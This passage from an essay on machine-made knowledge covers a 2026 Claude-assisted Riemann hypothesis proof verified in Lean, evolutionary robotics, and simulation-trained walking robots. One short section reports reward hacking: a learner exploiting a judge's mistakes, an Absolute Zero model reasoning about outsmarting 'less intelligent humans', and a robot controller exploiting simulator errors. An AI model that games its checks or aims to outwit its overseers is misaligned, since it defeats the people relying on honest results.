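*Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reprints part of Alpöge's account, which gives some idea of who contributed what to the later success. Mathematicians had long ago proved a version of the hypothesis for a different number system. One argument for that version, by Sergei Stepanov, depends on multiplicity, the number of times a function has the same zero. Whole numbers have no obvious substitute for multiplicity. Alpöge wanted to combine two ideas that worked in a simplified problem, and he guided the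 work to a setting where something similar might be possible.

They planned to imitate multiplicity with a chain of theta lifts, operations that turn one highly symmetrical function into another. For a weighted sum over primes and their powers up to X, Claude suggested a chain of about √X lifts, or 1,000 when X is a million. Alpöge singled out this suggestion as one that would astonish other mathematicians, and said there had been tens of similar ones. He also said that he had little mastery of some of the advanced theory in the proof and that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line".

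In *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude*, Marcus (2026) stresses how much guidance this took. Alpöge is an exceptional mathematician who worked with Claude for months, and Marcus doubts that current AI could have found the proof alone. Claude's failure in August is only weak support for that view, because new results had appeared by the time of the proof and the model may have improved. Alpöge's timeline starts with a related result that OpenAI announced on October 6 and ends with the finished argument on November 16. No one has reported running the same model from the same starting point without Alpöge.

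The proof checker determined whether the result was right, regardless of who had found it. Alpöge released about 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a small program called a kernel tests each step of a proof against fixed rules of logic. For example, if the kernel has accepted "A" and "if A then B", it will accept "B". It rejects any step that doesn't follow from the rules, even if the step looks plausible.

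The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof a day later. Volunteers confirmed that the code compiled, that several independently written checkers accepted it, and that it proved exactly the statement in Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics. Experts in Lean and number theory had already checked that this statement expressed the Riemann hypothesis. In *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), Michael Rubinstein, a number theorist at the University of Waterloo, reports his own tests, in which he compiled all 175,187 files and found that the theorems depended only on Lean's three standard axioms. He later confirmed a version that Anthropic staff and Claude had shortened to about 76,000 lines.

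Samuel's claim passes this test in one sense. The hypothesis follows from the axioms, so the proof is computed knowledge. A programmer could write a few lines of code that list every possible text in order of length and check each one with Lean. Given unlimited time, this program would print a proof of the Riemann hypothesis. But if the shortened proof has 50 characters a line, it is 3.8 million characters long, and with 100 possible characters there are 10^7,600,000 texts of that length. Hardly anyone would say that the programmer had put the proof into the computer. The achievement lies in selecting the right text, as Ashby argued about the molecules that spell out equations.

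The claim is false if it means that a machine can produce only ideas that some person has already had. People had supplied a great deal, including the published mathematics that Claude learned from, the axioms, the problem and Alpöge's plan. But none of them had supplied the proof, and by Alpöge's account some of its important steps came from Claude. The checker verifies that those steps work, but it can't determine how much credit Alpöge and Claude each deserve.

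It also cannot explain the proof. *After the heroes* (McBurnett, 2026) quotes the mathematician Kevin Buzzard as saying "we don't even know why the theorem is true". Rubinstein is writing a guide for human readers with the help of several AI systems. The 265-page draft of November 22 still relied on thirteen statements that it did not prove.

### Why a fixed checker makes learning easier

The rules of chess and the Lean kernel are exact. A chess program, for example, can't win by making a lost position look good. A machine that learns from a judge's opinion may learn to exploit the judge's mistakes, which is why DeepSeek avoided a neural judge. In the Riemann case, volunteers also ran the checkers on a plain export of the proof to prevent any malicious code in the original files from interfering with the checks.

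Checking an answer also takes much less work than finding one. AlphaZero played about 44 million games of chess against itself in nine hours. At an hour a game, two people would need about 5,000 years to play that many without a break. AlphaZero needed thousands of specialised chips to play this fast, but failures used up only computing time. Mathematicians searched for a proof of the Riemann hypothesis for 167 years, and computers checked one in about a day.

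A complete checker covers everything that counts as success. The rules of Go fully determine who wins, and Lean fully checks whether a proof is valid. R1-Zero's checker was less complete because it compared only the final answer, so it could reward a lucky guess or two errors that cancelled out. Tests for code can also miss bugs. In one Absolute Zero experiment, a model from a different family wrote in its reasoning about outsmarting "less intelligent humans". The code checker could not penalize this because it checked only whether the answers were right.

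People wrote each of these checkers, and a mistake in one can misdirect all the learning that follows. If Mathlib's definition had contained an error, the kernel might have accepted a valid proof of the wrong theorem, much as a similar error would have taught Samuel's program to excel at give-away checkers. Absolute Zero's model could write its own problems, but it couldn't change what the code output when the computer ran it.

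Opinions differ on how far success in these fields will carry over to others. The AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, whom Mowshowitz quotes, expects the methods behind the Riemann proof to make AI very good at anything that people can definitely test, including the design of better AI. Williams thinks models may solve the hardest problems in mathematics and still struggle to plan a wedding. Both could be right, because a wedding has no exact test. The guests may disagree about how it went, and the planner can't repeat it a million times to learn what works.

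## Robots whose controllers were evolved

In evolutionary robotics, which began in the early 1990s, people write a score for the robot's behaviour and use an evolutionary algorithm to find the controller. They don't have to work out how the robot should respond to each sensor reading. They do have to decide what counts as doing the task well, because driving along a corridor, unlike chess, has no rules that define success.

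Researchers often use a small neural network as the controller and list its weights as a string of numbers. For each wheel, the network multiplies each sensor reading by a weight, adds up the results and turns the sum into a speed. If the left sensor has a positive weight for the left wheel and a negative one for the right wheel, a wall on the left makes the robot turn right. The first strings are random, so most make the robot spin or crash. The algorithm tests each string on the robot, scores the result and breeds new strings from the better ones, as in Mitchell's example with eight bits.

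### The Khepera experiment

Floreano and Mondada (1994), in *Automatic Creation of an Autonomous Agent*, ran this whole process on a real robot when most researchers relied on simulation. Their robot, Khepera, is round and 55 millimetres across, with two wheels and eight infrared sensors that detect nearby objects, six on one side and two on the other. It drove around a looped corridor 8 to 12 centimetres wide, connected by cable to a workstation. The network also used the motors' previous state, so each move depended partly on the last. About twenty numbers described the whole controller.

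Each generation had 80 controllers. Each controller drove for 80 steps of 300 milliseconds, or 24 seconds. The robot then moved at random for five seconds, so that the next controller didn't simply inherit a good or bad position. A generation took 39 minutes, and 100 generations took about 65 hours. At each step, the controller scored

V × (1 − √Δv) × (1 − i)

where V is the average speed of the wheels, Δv is the difference between their speeds, and i is the reading of the most active sensor, which rises as an object gets closer. All three run from 0 to 1.

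| What the robot does | V | Δv | i | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stands still in the open | 0 | 0 | 0.1 | 0 |
| Spins on the spot at full speed | 1 | 1 | 0.1 | 0 |
| Drives straight at a nearby wall | 0.5 | 0 | 0.8 | 0.10 |
| Curves gently in the open | 0.5 | 0.04 | 0.1 | 0.36 |
| Drives straight in the open | 0.5 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.45 |

The formula already rewards the robot for moving fast, driving straight and keeping away from objects. It also rules out the two easiest ways to avoid walls, standing still and spinning. An engineer programming the robot by hand would probably start from much the same list.

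By about the 50th generation, the best controllers drove complete laps without touching the walls. They had also acquired some habits that weren't part of the formula. The formula gives the same score for driving in either direction, but in every run the robots ended up driving with the six sensors in front. Those that drove the other way got stuck in corners and soon disappeared from the population.

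The best controllers also never went faster than 48 millimetres per second, although the motors could reach 80 and the formula rewarded speed. At full speed, the robot would have travelled 24 millimetres between sensor readings, and it had only 25 millimetres to spare in the narrowest parts of the corridor. An engineer could have worked out a sensible speed limit from these figures, but Floreano and Mondada had not set one, and the robots developed theirs by crashing.

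Floreano and Mondada compared their evolved robots with a well-known design by the neuroscientist Valentino Braitenberg, in which an active sensor speeds up the motor on its own side and slows the other one. Such a robot gets stuck when matching sensors on both sides are equally active, because the effects cancel out. The best evolved robots never got stuck this way, because their next move also depended on what they had just done. Floreano and Mondada had provided the connections that made this possible but hadn't specified how to use them.

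They described the human role as "rather small", limited to the survival criterion and the overall structure of the network. This description leaves out the corridor, the sensors and the wheels. The wheels matter a great deal because a wheeled robot can move as soon as its motors turn on, while a legged robot must first coordinate a dozen or more joints.

*Evolution of Homing Navigation in a Real Mobile Robot* describes a later experiment in which Floreano and Mondada specified less in the formula and more in the robot's surroundings. They dropped the term for driving straight and gave Khepera a simulated battery, which it could recharge at a spot marked by a light. The formula had no term for the battery or the charger, but a robot with an empty battery stopped earning points, and the charger stood beside a wall, where the formula's last term kept the score low. The evolved robots learned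 to drive around, return to recharge and leave again, and their networks developed an internal map that nobody had designed.

### Seven kinds of score

In *Fitness functions in evolutionary robotics* (2008), Nelson, Barlow and Doitsidis surveyed experiments on real robots and sorted them by how much knowledge of the task the fitness function contained. They regarded an experiment as an advance if it evolved a harder behaviour, or the same behaviour with less of that knowledge.

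| Class | Prior knowledge in the score | What earns a high score | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | Very high | Reproducing known correct outputs | Copying the commands of a person who steers the robot |
| Behavioural | High | Acting in ways the designer expects to work | Khepera's speed, straightness and distance from walls |
| Functional incremental | Moderate to high | A simple skill, then harder ones | Approaching a wall, then a target, then a triangle but not a rectangle |
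| Tailored | Moderate | Partial success, sometimes along with prescribed behaviour | Pushing a peg closer to a light |
| Environmental incremental | Moderate | The same result in harder and harder surroundings | Carrying a peg out of an arena, first with the peg already in the gripper |
| Competitive | Very low to moderate | Doing better than other evolving robots | Catching another robot quickly, or escaping for as long as possible |
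| Aggregate | Very low | The final result only | Distance walked on a treadmill |

Khepera's corridor formula belongs to the second most informed class because it scores only how the robot drives, not what it achieves. Some behavioural scores contain even more of the designer's knowledge. In 1998, Nick Jakobi evolved a controller for an eight-legged walking robot using a score that specified a desired movement for each of four situations, such as an object within range on one side. Nelson and colleagues wrote that such a system has been "programmed in a roundabout way".

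For simple tasks, the extra knowledge often turned out to be unnecessary. Frank Hoffmann and his colleague Montealegre scored a Lego robot only on the length of the path it drove. After 20 generations, the evolved controller steered the robot around a course without hitting obstacles, slightly faster than a controller written by hand. They didn't need to penalize collisions separately, because a robot that hits a wall stops covering distance. The term for avoiding walls in Khepera's formula was therefore convenient but not necessary, at least for a task like this.

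The hardest tasks in the survey combined three or four skills, and researchers had evolved robots to do them using both detailed and simple scores. Stefano Nolfi's robot found pegs, picked them up and dropped them outside an arena in over 90% of attempts, but his scoring procedure was so specific that only one overall strategy could evolve. Another group evolved controllers for the same task in simulation, using a score based only on how soon the robot finished. Genci Capi and Kenji Doya evolved a robot that visited three places in a fixed order. They added a point for each correct visit, subtracted one for each wrong visit, and penalized robots that only spun around.

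Andrew Nelson and Edward Grant had teams of robots search a maze for each other's marker and scored them on wins, draws and losses. After 450 generations, the best controllers were competitive with controllers that people had written for the same game.

Purely aggregate scores did well mainly on simpler tasks such as walking, pushing a ball or steering a small blimp away from walls. In one failure, a winged robot scored on its height learned to flap and generate lift, but not enough to get off the ground. Nelson and colleagues note that researchers rarely publish failures, so their survey can't show how often each kind of score works. It does show that people could leave most of their knowledge out of the score and still evolve controllers as capable as any in the field, though even the best controllers could do little.

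Comparisons between laboratories are also difficult because the robots, tasks and algorithms differ. Hamann and Divband Soorati (2015), in *The Effect of Fitness Function Design on Performance in Evolutionary Robotics*, therefore compared four of the seven classes of score in simulation. They used the same evolutionary algorithm, NEAT, which can change a network's wiring as well as its weights, on tasks that included avoiding obstacles and returning to a goal. They measured how quickly evolution settled on a solution, how well the best controllers could adapt, and how each did when judged by the other classes' scores. They concluded that more prior knowledge in the score can make it easier to evolve a controller for a task, and that researchers should consider the class of score when they compare experiments.

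An earlier experiment suggests that this is true of only some prior knowledge. Ida Sprinkhuizen-Kuyper and her colleagues evolved robots to push a box, using four ways of scoring their performance. The simplest score, based on how far the box moved and whether the robot stayed near it, gave the best results. The others rewarded details such as active front sensors and equal wheel speeds. All four produced reasonable controllers and the differences were not statistically firm, but the designers' ideas about how a good robot should push didn't seem to help.

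### The bootstrap problem

Simple scores can work, but the main reason to use more complicated ones is the bootstrap problem. Under a simple score, every controller in the first generation may score zero, which leaves the algorithm to choose parents at random.

Suppose a robot has to find an object and carry it home, and one random controller in a million succeeds. With 80 controllers in a generation, the first success would take 12,500 generations on average. At Khepera's rate of 39 minutes per generation, that is about eleven months, and the controllers would not improve until then. The machine that had to make twenty correct decisions before its first reward had the same problem, and it got started by imitating people. Designers of evolved robots usually deal with the problem by dividing the task into stages.

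The simulated peg task shows how much of the designers' knowledge the training stages can contain. The scoring never changed, but for the first 100 generations each robot started with the peg in its gripper and only had to carry it out of the arena. For the next 400, it started with the peg in front of it. It had to search for the peg only in the last 100. The designers left the solution out of the score, but they had to know what a solution looked like to choose these starting positions. Nelson and Grant provided a different kind of help in their maze game. Whenever no controller in the population could win a game, the algorithm temporarily scored robots on how far they travelled, with penalties for getting stuck or overdriving the motors.

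*An overview on automatic design of robot controllers for complex tasks* (Matteini, 2015) describes several more examples. Faustino Gomez and Risto Miikkulainen found that a predator made little progress when it faced fast prey from the start. They then gave it eight increasingly difficult tasks, beginning with prey that stood still, and it eventually learned to catch the fast prey. Miguel Duarte and his colleagues wanted a robot to leave a room, follow a light signal through a maze, find another robot and bring it back. They divided the work by hand among seven networks, four for basic skills and three that chose between them, and evolved each separately. The robot solved the task in 22 of 24 cases.

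Designers can also make a robot's body change in stages. Bongard evolved simulated legged robots to move towards a light. Good results took 30 hours of computing when the robots had their final bodies from the start, but less than ten when they began without legs and grew them in stages. This saving came from a sequence of bodies that Bongard had planned. According to Discover's *Robots That Evolve Like Animals Are Tough and Smart—Like Animals*, he had programmed the changes in body shape in advance, and only the controllers evolved.

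People don't always have to plan the stages. Matteini reports that Haith and colleagues divided the reward for solving a version of a task by the number of other robots that had already solved it. The easy versions soon became worth little, so evolution concentrated on those that the population could only just solve. The model in Absolute Zero got more reward for setting itself problems that it seldom solved, which has a similar effect. Haith and colleagues' method needed more generations than a schedule they had tuned by hand, but it did much better than starting with the full task.

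### Evolving sensors and bodies

A fixed body can make a task easy or impossible before evolution begins, so some researchers have let the algorithm change the body too. *Artificial Evolution* (Husbands, Harvey and colleagues, 1997) describes work at the University of Sussex in which a robot's network and the layout of its visual sensors evolved together. In one experiment, a camera hung from a frame that could move it around an arena. The robot had to approach a white wall, then a target on the wall, and finally a triangle while avoiding a rectangle.

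The network had only two visual inputs, and evolution determined which parts of the camera image fed them. Two small patches can be enough to distinguish these shapes. If one patch is directly above the other, a vertical edge crosses both at the same moment as the camera turns, while a sloping edge crosses one before the other. After 20 generations on each of the three stages, the robot could pick out the triangle. People had chosen the camera, the number of inputs and the three stages, but nobody had defined a triangle or chosen where the robot should look.

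In 2000, Hod Lipson and Jordan Pollack of Brandeis University evolved robots' bodies as well as their controllers. Their building blocks were straight bars, joints, motors that made bars longer or shorter, and artificial neurons to drive the motors. A mutation could add a part, remove one or change its length. They scored each machine only on how far it moved in a simulator. They then made some of the successful designs with a 3D printer and fitted the motors by hand. The real machines could crawl, although no engineer had sketched their shapes. But they had no sensors, so they repeated the same movements whatever was in front of them.

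Nelson and colleagues put this experiment in their least informed class because its score measured only distance. But the bars and extending motors it used could already push against a floor. A search that started from loose metal and wire would have faced the bootstrap problem again. Even a distance score can need care. Macinnes and Di Paolo, who evolved bodies made of Lego and motors, let each simulated robot settle before measuring, because otherwise a tall robot could have scored by falling over.

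Newer methods search for robot bodies faster, but researchers still choose the goal and the environment. Northwestern University's *Instant Evolution* describes an AI system from Sam Kriegman's group that designed a walking robot in seconds. The researchers had asked it for a robot that could walk across a flat surface.

### Deutsch's walking robot

Mouret (2020) counts the design of "evolvable representations" among the field's successes. A representation determines what a string can describe and what happens when a mutation changes the string. People usually choose the representation, and Deutsch thinks that by doing so they may supply the robot's knowledge.

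In 2011, Deutsch imagined a graduate student who wants to build a robot that walks well. She designs its legs and sensors, then divides walking into smaller problems, such as turning by any given angle, and writes a subroutine for each. Together the subroutines form a language for describing ways to walk. When she runs out of ideas, she lets an evolutionary algorithm vary programs in this language and keep those that pass her tests. After thousands of rounds the robot walks well, and she reports that it evolved to do so.

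Deutsch accepts that this is variation and selection, but he doubts that it creates any knowledge. The student's subroutines contain general truths about geometry and mechanics, and they work in situations she never considered. She also designed the language with the robot's intended abilities in mind. Her own creativity could therefore explain the result, and she cannot rule that out. He compared her with people impressed by the chatbots of the time, which seemed to understand because programmers had written templates for their replies. That comparison is weaker now that language models learn without such templates.

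Deutsch also noticed that evolved robots tend to stop improving once they reach the intended goal, as they would if all their knowledge had come from the programmer. He admits that this isn't conclusive, because natural evolution can also get stuck.

Deutsch proposed a test that would remove the student's contribution. The experimenter would take a walking robot that people already use for something else and replace its program with random numbers. Mutations would be limited to the kinds of errors that occur in its processor anyway, but the number of simulated trials would be unlimited. If the robot ever walks better than it did originally, Deutsch will admit that he was mistaken. The robot could succeed only if a useful language for describing movements evolved along with the movements, as the genetic code evolved along with the first organisms.

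His doubt fits his wider view that knowledge has only two known sources, natural selection and human minds. The podcast episode *Deutsch's Theory of Knowledge* calls this the "two sources hypothesis". Anyone who accepts it also has to say that people supplied every new idea in the November 2026 proof of the Riemann hypothesis, including those in the steps that Alpöge credits to Claude.

Some of the experiments fit Deutsch's story well. Ulrich Nehmzow evolved programs for Lego robots from building blocks that already included obstacle avoidance, and Nelson and colleagues couldn't tell how much the robots had learned. Sonia Chernova and Manuela Veloso evolved only twelve settings of a walking program for Sony's robot dog, so most of the knowledge about walking came from the people who wrote the program. Yet the evolved gait was 20% faster than the best one that people had tuned by hand. Those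 people had the same program and the same twelve settings but hadn't found the faster combination, so at least that much came from the trials on the real dog.

Khepera is a harder case for Deutsch. Its network contained no subroutines for turning or avoiding walls, only connections with random weights. The formula described much of the desired behaviour, but neither the formula nor the network favoured one end of the robot or a speed of 48 millimetres per second. Both depended on how this robot's sensors worked in this corridor, and evolution found them through trials on the real robot. Under the distinction between computed and observed knowledge, they count as a small amount of observed knowledge. Deutsch could reply that people built the robot and the corridor, but people don't know every fact about the things they build.

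His objection is stronger for Lipson and Pollack's machines, which evolved in a simulator. The machines' shapes followed from the parts, the simulated physics and the score, all of which people had specified. So asking whether the search created knowledge is the same as asking whether self-play does.

Evolved robots stop improving, but this doesn't help much to settle the question. Nelson and colleagues expect improvement to stop when the score can no longer separate good controllers from better ones. Khepera's top speed also stopped rising, but its sensors couldn't have kept up with a much higher speed. Nolfi and Floreano evolved predators and prey against each other, so that each faced opponents that were also evolving. Both improved for about 25 generations and then went through cycles of better and worse performance. This is some support for Deutsch, since these robots didn't go on accumulating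 skills even when the task kept changing.

Another objection uses Deutsch's own definition of knowledge as adapted information that causes itself to remain in existence. The Theory of Anything's *The Constructor Theory of Knowledge* summarises co-host Bruce Nielson's point that the walking robot's program seems to meet this definition. The algorithm keeps copying the program because it makes the robot walk well. A defender of Deutsch could answer that a computer does the copying and that people wrote its instructions. But genes also depend on the cell's machinery to copy them. Unless the definition also specifies who may build the copying machinery, it gives no reason to count the gene as knowledge and exclude the controller.

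It would be impressive if a robot passed Deutsch's test, but a failure would show very little about whether evolution can create knowledge. Almost any random program would leave the robot motionless, so nearly every controller would score zero and there would be no differences in score to select on. Evolution would therefore probably fail the test even if it can create knowledge under better conditions.

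A fairer test would keep the human contribution the same and change only the surroundings. Researchers could evolve Kheperas in corridors of different widths, using the same network, formula and random starting weights. If the robots from wider corridors consistently settled on higher speeds, the programmer's representation could not explain the difference, because every robot would have had the same one.

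## Walking robots and a robot hand trained in simulation

A legged robot can fall over if its controller puts one foot in the wrong place, whereas Khepera stayed upright without any control. Engineers therefore used to build far more knowledge into walking machines than Floreano and Mondada built into Khepera. Since 2019, reinforcement learning in simulators has replaced much of the walking control that engineers once wrote by hand, and they now put much of their work into designing the reward and the simulated world.

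### What a hand-designed walking controller contains

Engineers usually divide a walking controller into modules. One module sets the gait timing, which is the schedule of when each foot is on the ground. In a trot, for example, diagonally opposite legs move together, and the engineer decides how many steps they take per second. Another module chooses where each foot will land, using a simple model of balance in which the robot is a heavy point on top of a leg that weighs nothing. In the simplest version, the robot comes to rest if it puts its foot

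v × √(h/g)

ahead of the point, where v is its speed, h is the height of the point and g is the acceleration due to gravity. At 0.5 metres per second and a height of half a metre, this distance is 11 centimetres. If the foot lands closer than that, the robot keeps tipping forwards. The remaining modules plan the foot's path through the air and drive the joints along it.

Hwangbo, Lee and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Agile and Dynamic Motor Skills for Legged Robots*, write that highly trained engineers spend months developing and tuning such a controller, and must repeat this work for every new robot or even a new manoeuvre. The simple models are accurate only for a narrow range of movements, so engineers keep the robot within that range, where it accelerates slowly and holds its body upright.

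Rough ground requires still more rules. Lee, Hwangbo and colleagues (2020) explain in *Learning Quadrupedal Locomotion over Challenging Terrain* that many controllers contain reflexes that start when an estimate of foot contact or slippage crosses a threshold. Mud, snow and vegetation can make these estimates unreliable, and engineers make the controller more complicated with every new situation they cover.

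### How ANYmal learned to walk

Both papers come from work at ETH Zurich on ANYmal, a dog-sized, four-legged robot with three motors in each leg. In 2019, Hwangbo and colleagues replaced the modules with a single neural network. It received the commanded speed and turning rate, the motion of the body and the recent states of the joints, and output a target position for each of the 12 joints. In four hours of training on an ordinary desktop computer, the simulated robot gained nine days of experience.

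The real robot then ran at 1.5 metres per second, beating its previous record of 1.2. When it followed random commands, its speed was off by 0.14 metres per second on average, compared with 0.23 for the best hand-designed controller, and it used about 30% less torque. The robot trotted, although nobody had specified a gait. A second network, trained for eleven hours, got ANYmal back on its feet from all nine fallen positions the researchers tried.

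These experiments took place on flat ground. Lee and colleagues wanted ANYmal to cross rough ground using only the sensors in its joints and body, without cameras. Reinforcement learning failed when they applied it directly, so they first trained a "teacher" network that received the exact shape and friction of the ground around each foot, which a simulator can provide but the real robot can't measure. A "student" network then learned to reproduce the teacher's actions from a history of joint and body readings. The training program also selected terrain that the robot could cross between 50% and 90% of the time, which dealt with the bootstrap problem without a hand-written schedule.

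The simulated ground was always rigid, with hills, steps and stairs, but the real robot also crossed snow, loose rubble and running water. In mud, it averaged 0.34 metres per second, compared with 0.20 for a hand-designed controller, which also fell often in the forest. In the DARPA Subterranean Challenge, a contest for robots that search underground spaces, the learned controller drove two robots through four 60-minute missions without a failure.

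It had also developed a reflex that nobody had specified. When its left front foot caught on a step, the robot raised that foot as high as 22.5 centimetres, compared with 12.9 centimetres in normal walking. It also reacted when an obstacle hit its shin, which a hand-written reflex triggered by foot contact would have missed.

But Lee and colleagues put back some prior knowledge that the 2019 network didn't use. A built-in formula moved each foot up and down 1.25 times a second, and the network adjusted the timing and position. That rate came from an earlier hand-designed controller for trotting, and the new controller produced only a trot. The designers thus specified more of the movement when they took on harder terrain, although the foot-trapping reflex still came from training.

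### One reward function in full

At each step of training, Lee and colleagues' teacher received a reward of

0.05 × forward speed + 0.05 × turning + 0.04 × steadiness + 0.01 × foot clearance + 0.02 × collisions + 0.025 × smoothness + 0.00002 × torque

The names stand for the following values.

| Term | Value |
|---|---|
| Forward speed | exp(−2(v − 0.6)²) if v, the speed in the commanded direction, is below 0.6 metres per second; otherwise 1. Zero if the command is to stop |
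| Turning | exp(−1.5(w − 0.6)²) if w, the turning rate in the commanded direction, is below 0.6 radians per second; otherwise 1 |
| Steadiness | exp(−1.5u²) + exp(−1.5r²), where u is the speed across the commanded direction (or the whole speed after a stop command) and r is the rate of rolling and pitching |
| Foot clearance | The share of swinging feet that are higher than the ground around them |
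| Collisions | Minus the number of contacts between the ground and parts other than the feet |
| Smoothness | Minus the length of f₃ − 2f₂ + f₁, where f₁, f₂ and f₃ are the last three sets of target foot positions |
| Torque | Minus the sum of the sizes of the joint torques, in newton-metres |

The target of 0.6 metres per second was the top speed of the earlier hand-designed controller on flat ground. A robot that stays on the spot gets exp(−0.72), or about 49% of the full reward for forward speed. The reward increases with speed until the robot reaches the target.

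The foot clearance reward specifies how the robot should walk, since a robot rewarded only for arriving could drag its feet. It therefore resembles the behavioural fitness function that Floreano and Mondada wrote for Khepera. The smoothness term penalises sudden changes in movement but not steady movement. The term is zero if one foot's target moves by 2 centimetres at every step, but a target that has been still and then jumps by 2 centimetres incurs a penalty of 0.025 × 0.02 = 0.0005.

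The torque term protects the motors and saves energy. If each of the 12 joints exerts 10 newton-metres, it subtracts 12 × 10 × 0.00002 = 0.0024, about a twentieth of the maximum reward for forward speed. The formula has no term for joint limits, which Hwangbo and colleagues had handled by ending the simulated run, with a penalty of 1, whenever a joint went past its limit.

Designing such a reward takes much less time than designing a controller. Hwangbo and colleagues estimated that someone who understood both the task and reinforcement learning needed about two days to tune the penalties and starting positions for walking. Tuning them for getting up after a fall took about a week, partly because the person who trained that behavior had never worked with a real robot. It was easy to make the simulated robot stand up, but harder to write penalties that stopped it from swinging its legs dangerously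 or hitting the ground too hard.

### How one weight changes the gait

The weights are as important as the terms. In Hwangbo and colleagues' experience, a low penalty on torque and joint speed led to unnatural movements, while a high one made the robot stand still. Kordos, Franz and colleagues (2026), in *LoComposition*, measured the effect of a single weight on a four-legged robot, the Unitree Go2. Their reward was

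tracking − energy weight × mechanical power

The tracking part reaches its maximum of 1.5 when the robot exactly follows the commanded speed and turning rate. The researchers left out all instructions about gait, including how long a foot should stay in the air, and trained controllers with different energy weights.

| | Energy weight 0 | Energy weight 0.008 |
|---|---|---|
| Gait | Bounding | Trotting |
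| Cost of transport on flat ground in simulation | 1.18 | 0.28 |
| Average terrain level reached in simulation | 3.72 | 3.11 |
| Time with no foot on the ground | 22–26% | None |
| Hardest course on the real robot | 0 of 5 runs | 4 of 5 runs |

The cost of transport is the energy a robot uses divided by its weight times the distance it covers. When a robot with a cost of transport of 1.18 travels 10 metres, its joints do enough work to lift it 11.8 metres, compared with 2.8 metres at a cost of transport of 0.28.

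A rough calculation shows why such a small energy weight has such a large effect. If a 15-kilogram robot must move straight ahead at 1 metre per second, then at these costs of transport bounding takes about 174 watts and trotting about 41. With an energy weight of zero, both gaits earn a reward of 1.5. At 0.008, trotting earns 1.5 − 0.33 = 1.17 and bounding only 1.5 − 1.39 = 0.11. Standing still uses no mechanical power and earns about 0.52, mostly for not turning. Trotting therefore earns the most, and standing still earns more than bounding. If the energy weight were more than about three times as large, standing still would earn more than trotting too. Kordos and colleagues raised the weight gradually during training, so the robot could learn to walk while the energy penalty was still small.

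Kordos and colleagues also tested whether specifying a gait would help. When they added requirements for how long each foot should stay in the air and how many feet should touch the ground, the robot kept bounding, its cost of transport rose from 0.28 to 0.43, and it did not reach terrain as difficult as before. But when they removed the limits on torque, joint speed and similar quantities, the controller exploited errors in the simulator and violated at least one of the limits 53% of the time. Designers could therefore leave out their knowledge of gaits, but they still had to specify the limits of the motors. To train two other robots in simulation, the team changed only these limits and scaled the energy weight to each robot's mass.

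An energy penalty can also replace some older reward terms. *Minimizing Energy Consumption Leads to the Emergence of Gaits in Legged Robots* (2021) reports that training with an energy penalty reduced foot slip, joint speed and several other quantities that designers usually penalise separately. The form of the energy penalty may also affect the gait. Liang, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Energy Regularization for Autonomous Gait Transition and Energy-Efficient Quadruped Locomotion*, penalised energy per unit of distance, and their robot walked at low speeds and trotted at higher ones. Kordos and colleagues penalised energy per unit of time, which they think may be why their robot trotted at every speed.

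### The gap between simulator and reality

The bounding controller reached harder terrain than the trotting one in simulation but failed every run on the hardest real course. Kordos and colleagues suspected that small timing errors in the real robot were the cause, because bounding involves both take-offs and landings and is more sensitive to such errors. When they tested this by adding a 20-millisecond delay to the simulator, the trotting robot's speed error rose from 0.19 to 0.26 metres per second and the bounding robot's from 0.17 to 0.47.

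Roboticists call such differences the reality gap. For ANYmal, most of the gap was in the motors, whose springs, gears and software respond in ways that are hard to describe with equations. Hwangbo and colleagues trained one controller with idealised motors and another with a detailed motor model they had tuned for more than a week. On the real robot, neither controller could take a step without falling.

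Researchers solved the problem by training a small neural network to predict the torque that a motor would produce. To collect the data, they had a simple program move the real robot's legs for less than four minutes while people pushed the robot around. This data added observed knowledge about the motors to training that otherwise provided only knowledge computed in simulation.

Designers can also prepare a controller for facts they don't know. In domain randomisation, the simulator draws new values for quantities such as friction and mass many times during training, and the same controller has to cope with all of them. *SSR* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used these ranges, among others, for a humanoid robot.

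| Quantity | Range |
|---|---|
| Ground friction | 0.2 to 1.25 |
| Mass added to the body | −2 to 12.5 kilograms |
| Motor strength | 80% to 120% of normal |
| Delay before an action takes effect | 0 to 2 control steps, or up to 40 milliseconds |
| Change in speed from a push every 12 seconds | Up to 0.4 metres per second |

A controller may cope with such variation by always moving cautiously, or by working out the current conditions as it walks. Lee and colleagues found evidence that ANYmal's controller does the second. They trained another network to estimate friction from the activity inside the controller. When the robot stepped on a wet whiteboard, the estimate fell as soon as the first foot slipped, and it rose again about two seconds after the robot returned to normal ground. The controller got this information about the floor from its recent sensor readings, without any change to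 its weights.

People choose the ranges over which the simulated robot's properties vary, using what they know about the real robot and its failures. Hwangbo and colleagues expected their figures for ANYmal's parts to be wrong by up to about 20%, because the computer drawings left out cables and some electronics. They therefore trained the controller on 30 simulated versions of the robot, with masses varied by up to 15% and centres of mass by up to 2 centimetres. Ranges that are too narrow may not include the real robot's properties, while wide ones can make the controller less capable.

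Even with randomisation, designers rarely get everything right at the first attempt. In *Learning Sim-to-Real Humanoid Locomotion in 15 Minutes*, Seo, Sferrazza and colleagues (2025) report that engineers still have to correct and retrain repeatedly, the cycle that Javed objected to. This is one reason the team wanted training to be fast.

### The hand that solved a Rubik's cube

In *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand*, Akkaya, Andrychowicz and colleagues (2019) at OpenAI trained a five-fingered robot hand entirely in simulation. Their method, automatic domain randomisation, started with a single simulated environment. Whenever the hand performed well enough at the edge of the range over which a quantity varied, a program widened that range. People still decided which quantities could vary and how well the hand had to perform before the program widened a range.

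The network learned how to move the fingers, including how to turn the cube over and rotate one face without dropping it. A standard program, Kociemba's algorithm, solved the puzzle by computing which faces to turn, and the network made those turns. Nobody had a comparable method for moving five fingers around a slipping cube. There was little to gain from learning to solve the puzzle as well, because the rules of the cube are exact and people already had a fast method for solving it.

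The hand succeeded 60% of the time on scrambles that took 15 face turns to undo, and 20% of the time on the hardest scrambles, which took 26. If every turn were equally likely to fail, the hand would have completed about 94% to 97% of individual turns. A controller can be fairly reliable at each movement and still fail most long tasks. The learned part caused all the failures, because the algorithm's instructions were always correct for the cube it was given.

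The hand's network also had a memory, and Akkaya and colleagues saw signs that it adapted to its surroundings as it worked, much as ANYmal's controller did on the wet whiteboard.

### Humanoid robots in 2025 and 2026

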